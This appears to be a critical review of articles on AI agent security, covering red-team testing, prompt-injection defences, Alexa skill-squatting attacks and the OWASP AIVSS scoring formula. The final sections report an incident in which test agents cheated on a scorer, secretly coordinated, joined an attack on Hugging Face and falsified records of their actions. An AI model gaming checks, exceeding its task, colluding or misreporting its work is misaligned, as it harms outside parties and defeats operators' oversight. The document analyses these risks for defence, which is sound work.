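The value of a red-team test depends on who attacks. In the agent study, the 210 strongest attacks scored an average of 0.56 out of 1, against 0.18 for the weaker ones that Lakera released to the public. A company that tested its agent with the public set could greatly overestimate the agent's security.

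Red-teaming also takes persistence. The players who beat Gandalf's word filter in open chat needed between 16 and 22 prompts on average. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had one AI attack another across 21 scenarios, and the success rate was between 0 and 1 percent when they counted only the attacker's first attempt. A team that tries each attack only once will learn very little. Even a long and skilful test finds only the flaws its testers looked for, so a clean result doesn't guarantee that the system is secure.

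### Planning for the attack that gets through

A filter that judges intent is itself a model reading hostile text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that attackers who adapt to published defences can get past them. Lakera's Haber said in 2023 that no company could solve AI security, and Watts, the product manager there, told an audience in 2025 that language models seem vulnerable to injection because of how they are built.

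The alternative, which David C also recommends, is to design the system so that a successful injection achieves little. In his 2023 interview with Haber, Podjarny gave the example of a chatbot that answers questions about a company's staff. The developer could give the model the personnel records and tell it what to keep private, but then anyone who manipulates the model can get all the records. Or the developer could have the model write a database query, which the database runs under its own access rules. Podjarny advised avoiding the first design entirely because of prompt injection. The second handles fewer kinds of question, but an attacker has to get past the database's access rules as well as the model.

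*SecureGARD* (2026) tests a stricter version of this idea for agents. A fixed set of rules governs what the agent may do with its tools, whatever the model has read. In a standard set of simulated tasks, none of the attacks succeeded with any of the five models tested. The rules' great advantage over a semantic filter is that they don't depend on a model recognising an injection. But with no attack under way, the agents completed only 23 to 61 percent of their tasks. The rules were the same for all five models, so the spread comes from differences between the models, though the low level overall may not. The test also used a fixed set of attacks, and people who study the rules may find harmful actions that the rules permit.

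Giguere's list of remedies includes limits on what agents may do, but he puts filters first. For an agent with real powers, the limits should come first, because they still hold when a filter misses an attack.

Restricting what an agent can do doesn't prevent every attack, though. The travel planner in Giguere's video can put a fraudulent link in an itinerary without any special permissions, because its job is to write itineraries. Taking away its access to email or payments wouldn't protect the traveller, who would still see the link and might click on it. The planner's output needs to be checked, and a filter, even a simple list of approved sites, is a reasonable way to do that.

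## When an AI agent acts on a mistake, and how to score the danger

Giguere opens his August 2025 article with a problem that can arise without an attacker, a machine mishearing someone. He recalls a viral video in which two Scotsmen shout "eleven" at a voice-controlled lift that can't understand their accent. In the early days of Siri and Alexa, he writes, the worst outcome was an order for a toy elephant instead of an alarm for 11 p.m. Now that agents can make purchases and delete data, "a funny misunderstanding turns into a security incident". He thinks the assistants' speech recognition has changed much less than the power people have given them.

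### From a spoken command to an action

Giguere names the steps between a spoken command and an agent's action but doesn't follow a specific command through them. Suppose a support manager tells an agent, "Close Dana Reid's account."

The microphone has to pick up the speech. If the manager says "Don't close" and a door slams over the first word, the agent receives the opposite instruction. The microphone may also pick up a colleague at the next desk.

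A speech recogniser then turns the sound into a transcript. "Reid" and "Reed" sound the same, so if the company also has a customer called Dana Reed, even a more accurate recogniser could only guess which name was meant from the sound.

Next, the language model interprets the transcript. Even if the transcript is accurate, "close" could mean marking a support case as finished, suspending the account or deleting it.

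Finally, the agent acts by calling a tool. If that tool erases accounts permanently and nobody has to confirm the name, an error from any earlier step destroys a customer's data. A chatbot that made the same error would print an odd reply, which the manager would correct.

Giguere's examples are an agent that approves a financial transaction and one that deletes a user account. He reports no real case of either, so his article doesn't show how often this happens. His reasoning still holds, since a program that is allowed to delete accounts can also delete them by mistake. But a mishearing is no longer just an accident if someone finds a way to cause it or profit from it.

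### Skill squatting

Researchers had found such a way by 2018. An Alexa "skill" is an outside developer's app that a user opens by saying its name. Giguere describes "skill squatting", in which an attacker publishes a skill called "Capital Won" to catch people asking for the bank Capital One. His description merges two papers about different steps of the process.

Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018) introduced the term in *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, a study of how Alexa transcribes speech. They played Alexa 11,460 recordings of single words by 60 American speakers, each recording 50 times, and it got 68.9 percent right. Alexa probably did better in normal use, because words are easier to recognise in a sentence. Some errors were predictable, which helps an attacker. Alexa misheard 24 of the 188 words more than half the time, usually as the same wrong word.

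An attacker can register a skill under a word that Alexa mistakenly hears in place of another skill's name, then wait for Alexa to open it by mistake. Kumar and colleagues chose 27 vulnerable words using speech from half of the speakers and tried the attack on the other half. Alexa opened the wrong skill at least once for 25 of the words. It confused "coal" with "call" every time, but "main" with "Maine" only 3 percent of the time. The researchers used a private developer environment, so no customers were at risk, and the result doesn't show how well the attack would work in Amazon's store.

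The "Capital Won" example comes from *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2018), which calls the attack "voice squatting". One version works even when Alexa transcribes the command correctly. Alexa picked the skill whose name matched the longest stretch of the command, so a customer who said "open Capital One please" could get a malicious skill named "Capital One Please".

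Zhang and colleagues tested their attack in the real store. They published four harmless skills that imitated a popular one for sleep sounds, and about 2,700 people invoked them within a month. Some of those people may have wanted the imitations, but the skills also received commands that only the original could carry out.

These papers support Giguere's warning about predictable errors, but they contradict his suggestion that such errors used to be harmless. People could already do some of their banking through Alexa in 2018, and Kumar and colleagues built a working phishing attack on the American Express skill in early tests. A mistake is more harmful when a program can act on it, but an attacker can still use a program that only talks to ask for someone's password.

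Giguere also predicts that attacks will hide in accents, and some evidence supports this. Kumar and colleagues found words that Alexa reliably misheard only when the speakers were from certain regions or of one gender. Their attacks aimed at those groups worked significantly better on the intended targets for 8 of the 11 words chosen by region and 10 of the 12 chosen by gender.

### Checking the meaning and limiting the action

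One of Giguere's remedies is to cross-check voice, text and context to establish what the speaker meant. For the command about Dana Reid, whose name sounds like Reed's, the agent could check whether either person had recently asked to leave. If only Reid had, the agent could conclude that the manager meant Reid. If neither or both had, it should ask the manager.

An attacker may have written some of the context. For example, a forged email asking to close Dana Reed's account would make the wrong reading look right. The agent should therefore check records that outsiders can't edit and not treat its inbox as confirmation.

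Giguere cites no test of this remedy. The nearest evidence is in *SkillFence* (Hooda, Wallace and colleagues, 2022), which describes a defence against easily confused Alexa skills and evaluates it with data from 116 users. The defence secured 90.83 percent of the skills a user would need, with a false acceptance rate of 19.83 percent. That rate, roughly one wrong skill in five, may be tolerable for sleep sounds but would be far too high for payments.

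He also proposes limiting what agents can do based on how confident they are in the input. An agent that is unsure of a name might look up the account but not change it. A more confident agent might suspend the account, which is easy to reverse.

This only works if the recogniser's confidence matches its accuracy. When Alexa misheard "boil", it produced "Boyle" 94 percent of the time, and a recogniser that makes the same error so consistently may well be confident about it. The rule could also annoy people with accents the software understands less well, because they would have to confirm more of their commands.

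Basing the limit on the damage an action can do would be safer. The agent could read back the customer's full name and account number before every deletion, whatever its level of confidence, and the company could keep deleted accounts recoverable for a month. A large payment could need approval from a second person, which security staff call separation of duties. Giguere leaves both this and least privilege for "a further blog", though they would help more in his two examples than anything on his list.

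### Why he distrusts severity scores

Many companies decide which software flaws to fix first by using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The assessor answers standard questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attack needs a login, and how badly it would damage the system or others connected to it. A score of 9.0 or more is critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, and 4.0 to 6.9 is medium.

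In his Lakera article on severity scores, Giguere argues that people misuse CVSS even for ordinary software by treating a measure of severity as a measure of risk. They panic over a 9.8 and leave a 5.0 until last, while attackers ignore the scores and exploit whatever is easiest and most profitable. He says many people call patching by CVSS alone "security theatre".

He recommends adding the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) and the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, using evidence such as available attack code and past activity. The KEV list, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, records flaws that attackers have already used. A team should usually deal with a flaw that scores 5.0 and is on the KEV list before one that scores 9.8 but has a tiny estimated chance of being exploited.

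Giguere also complains that CVSS handles chains of attacks badly, where one weakness opens the way to another, that analysts score the same flaw differently, and that scores can arrive late. These criticisms are the soundest part of the article, and they fit his complaint in 2023 about scanners that report flaws without showing whether anyone can reach them. EPSS and KEV don't help much with a company's own agents, though, because both cover publicly catalogued flaws, which won't include a badly designed in-house agent.

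With agents, the same flaw can do very different amounts of damage. OWASP gives the example of an SQL injection flaw in a passive reporting tool, which would be much more dangerous in an agent that can read the database, understand the results and email them to a competitor.

### The formula that lowers critical scores

OWASP's answer is AIVSS, a scoring system for flaws in AI agents that starts from the CVSS score. The assessor also rates the agent on ten factors, giving 0 if a factor is absent, 0.5 if it is limited and 1 if it is fully present. The factors are:

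- acting without human approval
- access to powerful tools
- control through natural language
- use of information about its surroundings
- unpredictable behaviour
- reasoning that people can't trace
- memory between sessions
- changing identities or permissions
- work with other agents
- the ability to modify itself

In the version Giguere describes, the sum of these ratings is the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS), and the formula is:

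AIVSS = ((CVSS + AARS) / 2) × ThM

ThM is a threat multiplier that reflects whether attackers are exploiting the flaw. With ThM at 1, a moderate flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0 in a powerful agent with an AARS of 8.0 scores (5.0 + 8.0) / 2 = 6.5. A critical flaw of 9.8 in a limited agent with an AARS of 3.0 scores (9.8 + 3.0) / 2 = 6.4.

The critical flaw has lost 3.4 points and now ranks below the moderate one. The new ranking might be reasonable if the powerful agent is more dangerous, but the critical flaw's drop to a medium score conflicts with Giguere's claim that the score shows how much worse a flaw gets once an agent can act. Averaging lowers the score whenever the AARS is below the CVSS score, so an AARS of 0 would reduce the 9.8 to 4.9.

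A multiplier above 1 could fix some of this. Giguere writes that the score "climbs" when attacks are under way, but he gives no values for ThM. Two tens already average ten on his 0-to-10 scale, so a multiplier above 1 would push the top scores past the limit. In version 0.8, from March 2026, OWASP sets ThM at 1.00 for flaws under attack, 0.97 where a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 where nobody knows of an exploit, so an active attack leaves the score unreduced and the other two cases lower it.

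### What version 0.8 repairs

Version 0.8 drops the average. The agent's abilities now close part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10:

AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors / 10) × ThM

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection. With no mitigation and ThM at 1, the moderate flaw scores 5.0 + (5.0 × 0.8) = 9.0. Under the same conditions, the critical flaw scores 9.8 + (0.2 × 0.3) = 9.86, which rounds to 9.9.

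| Case | CVSS | Sum of factors | Averaging formula | Version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate flaw, powerful agent | 5.0 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 9.0 |
| Critical flaw, limited agent | 9.8 | 3.0 | 6.4 | 9.9 |

The critical flaw ranks first again, and an agent's abilities can no longer reduce a score. But both flaws now count as critical, and OWASP's own ten examples, one for each of its main agent risks, show a similar shift toward higher ratings. Under CVSS, three are critical, three high, three medium and one low. Under AIVSS, seven are critical and three high. OWASP chose these cases to illustrate serious risks and assumed weak protection, so a real company's results would vary more. Still, AIVSS won't help much if a team already has too many critical findings, because it produces more of them.

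The new formula also does little about Giguere's main complaint, that severity scores don't reflect what attackers are doing. For the critical flaw in the table, the difference between an active attack and no known exploit is 0.03 points before rounding. For the moderate flaw it is 2 points, but the default multiplier is almost the same for a demonstration as for an attack.

Tool access can raise the score twice, because OWASP tells assessors to include every system the agent can reach when they calculate the CVSS score, and then to rate the agent's tools as one of the ten factors. Strong protection multiplies the score by 0.67, so a flaw behind it can score at most 6.7, which is medium, even if its CVSS score is 10. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and wants to adjust it as companies report their experience.

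OWASP also warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, meaning that they rank flaws, but the difference between 5 and 6 may not equal the difference between 9 and 10. OWASP therefore tells users not to average scores across findings, and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equally urgent.

The warning is about finished scores, but the sum of factors has a similar weakness. Adding the ratings assumes that moving from 0 to 0.5 raises the risk equally for every factor, so control through natural language matters as much as freedom to act without approval. OWASP offers no measurements to support those equal weights. The security vendor Spektion describes AIVSS as early-stage, which seems fair.

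The list of factors may be more useful than the total. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of a long-running assistant. The CVSS score is only 2.1, but the AIVSS score is 7.1. OWASP advises restricting the agent in such cases, because fixing the technical flaw would change little. Removing the assistant's long-term memory and its ability to change its own goals would lower the sum of factors from 6.5 to 4.5 and the AIVSS score to 5.5. The exact numbers aren't very reliable, but they help identify a sensible repair.

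### Lakera's part in the list of risks

Giguere writes that Lakera's experience helped shape three of the ten risk categories in AIVSS. They are tool misuse, where an agent uses a tool in a harmful or unintended way; cascading failure, where one mistake spreads through connected systems; and untraceability, where nobody can reconstruct what an agent did. OWASP credits Giguere as a contributor to version 0.5 but doesn't say whether he worked on these three categories.

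OWASP also publishes a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, separate from its list for language models, which includes excessive agency. According to version 0.8, the agentic list derives from the AIVSS categories, and OWASP says it does not independently validate them. Finding the same risk in both documents is therefore not evidence that two groups of experts reached the same conclusion.

### Do agents "unintentionally conspire"?

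Giguere writes that agents act, improvise and "unintentionally conspire". The best public test of this claim is an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, which the independent evaluator METR describes in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which each agent was supposed to work alone. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents assigned them began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have been searching mainly for clues about how the test's automated scorer worked.

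Improvisation is a fair description of this. It is also fair to call it a conspiracy, because agents gave each other assignments and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. The agents coordinated on purpose, and METR found that they joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks, so "unintentionally" is true only of OpenAI, which hadn't planned any of it.

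The incident is also relevant to untraceability. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents falsified part of the record of their actions, though only on a small scale in the cases it found. These numbers are approximate because three investigators had six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts to review, and they relied heavily on AI tools that METR calls "often-unreliable".

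The incident is evidence that agents can coordinate in ways their operators never intended. It doesn't support Giguere's argument about misheard commands or his warnings about prompt injection, because the agents hadn't misunderstood an instruction and no outsider had secretly given them one.

AIVSS gives that danger little weight. Work with other agents is one of ten factors, so it can raise a flaw's score by at most a tenth of the difference between its CVSS score and 10. An assessor who relied on OpenAI's design might have rated this factor zero, the rating for an isolated agent, because the agents were supposed to be isolated.
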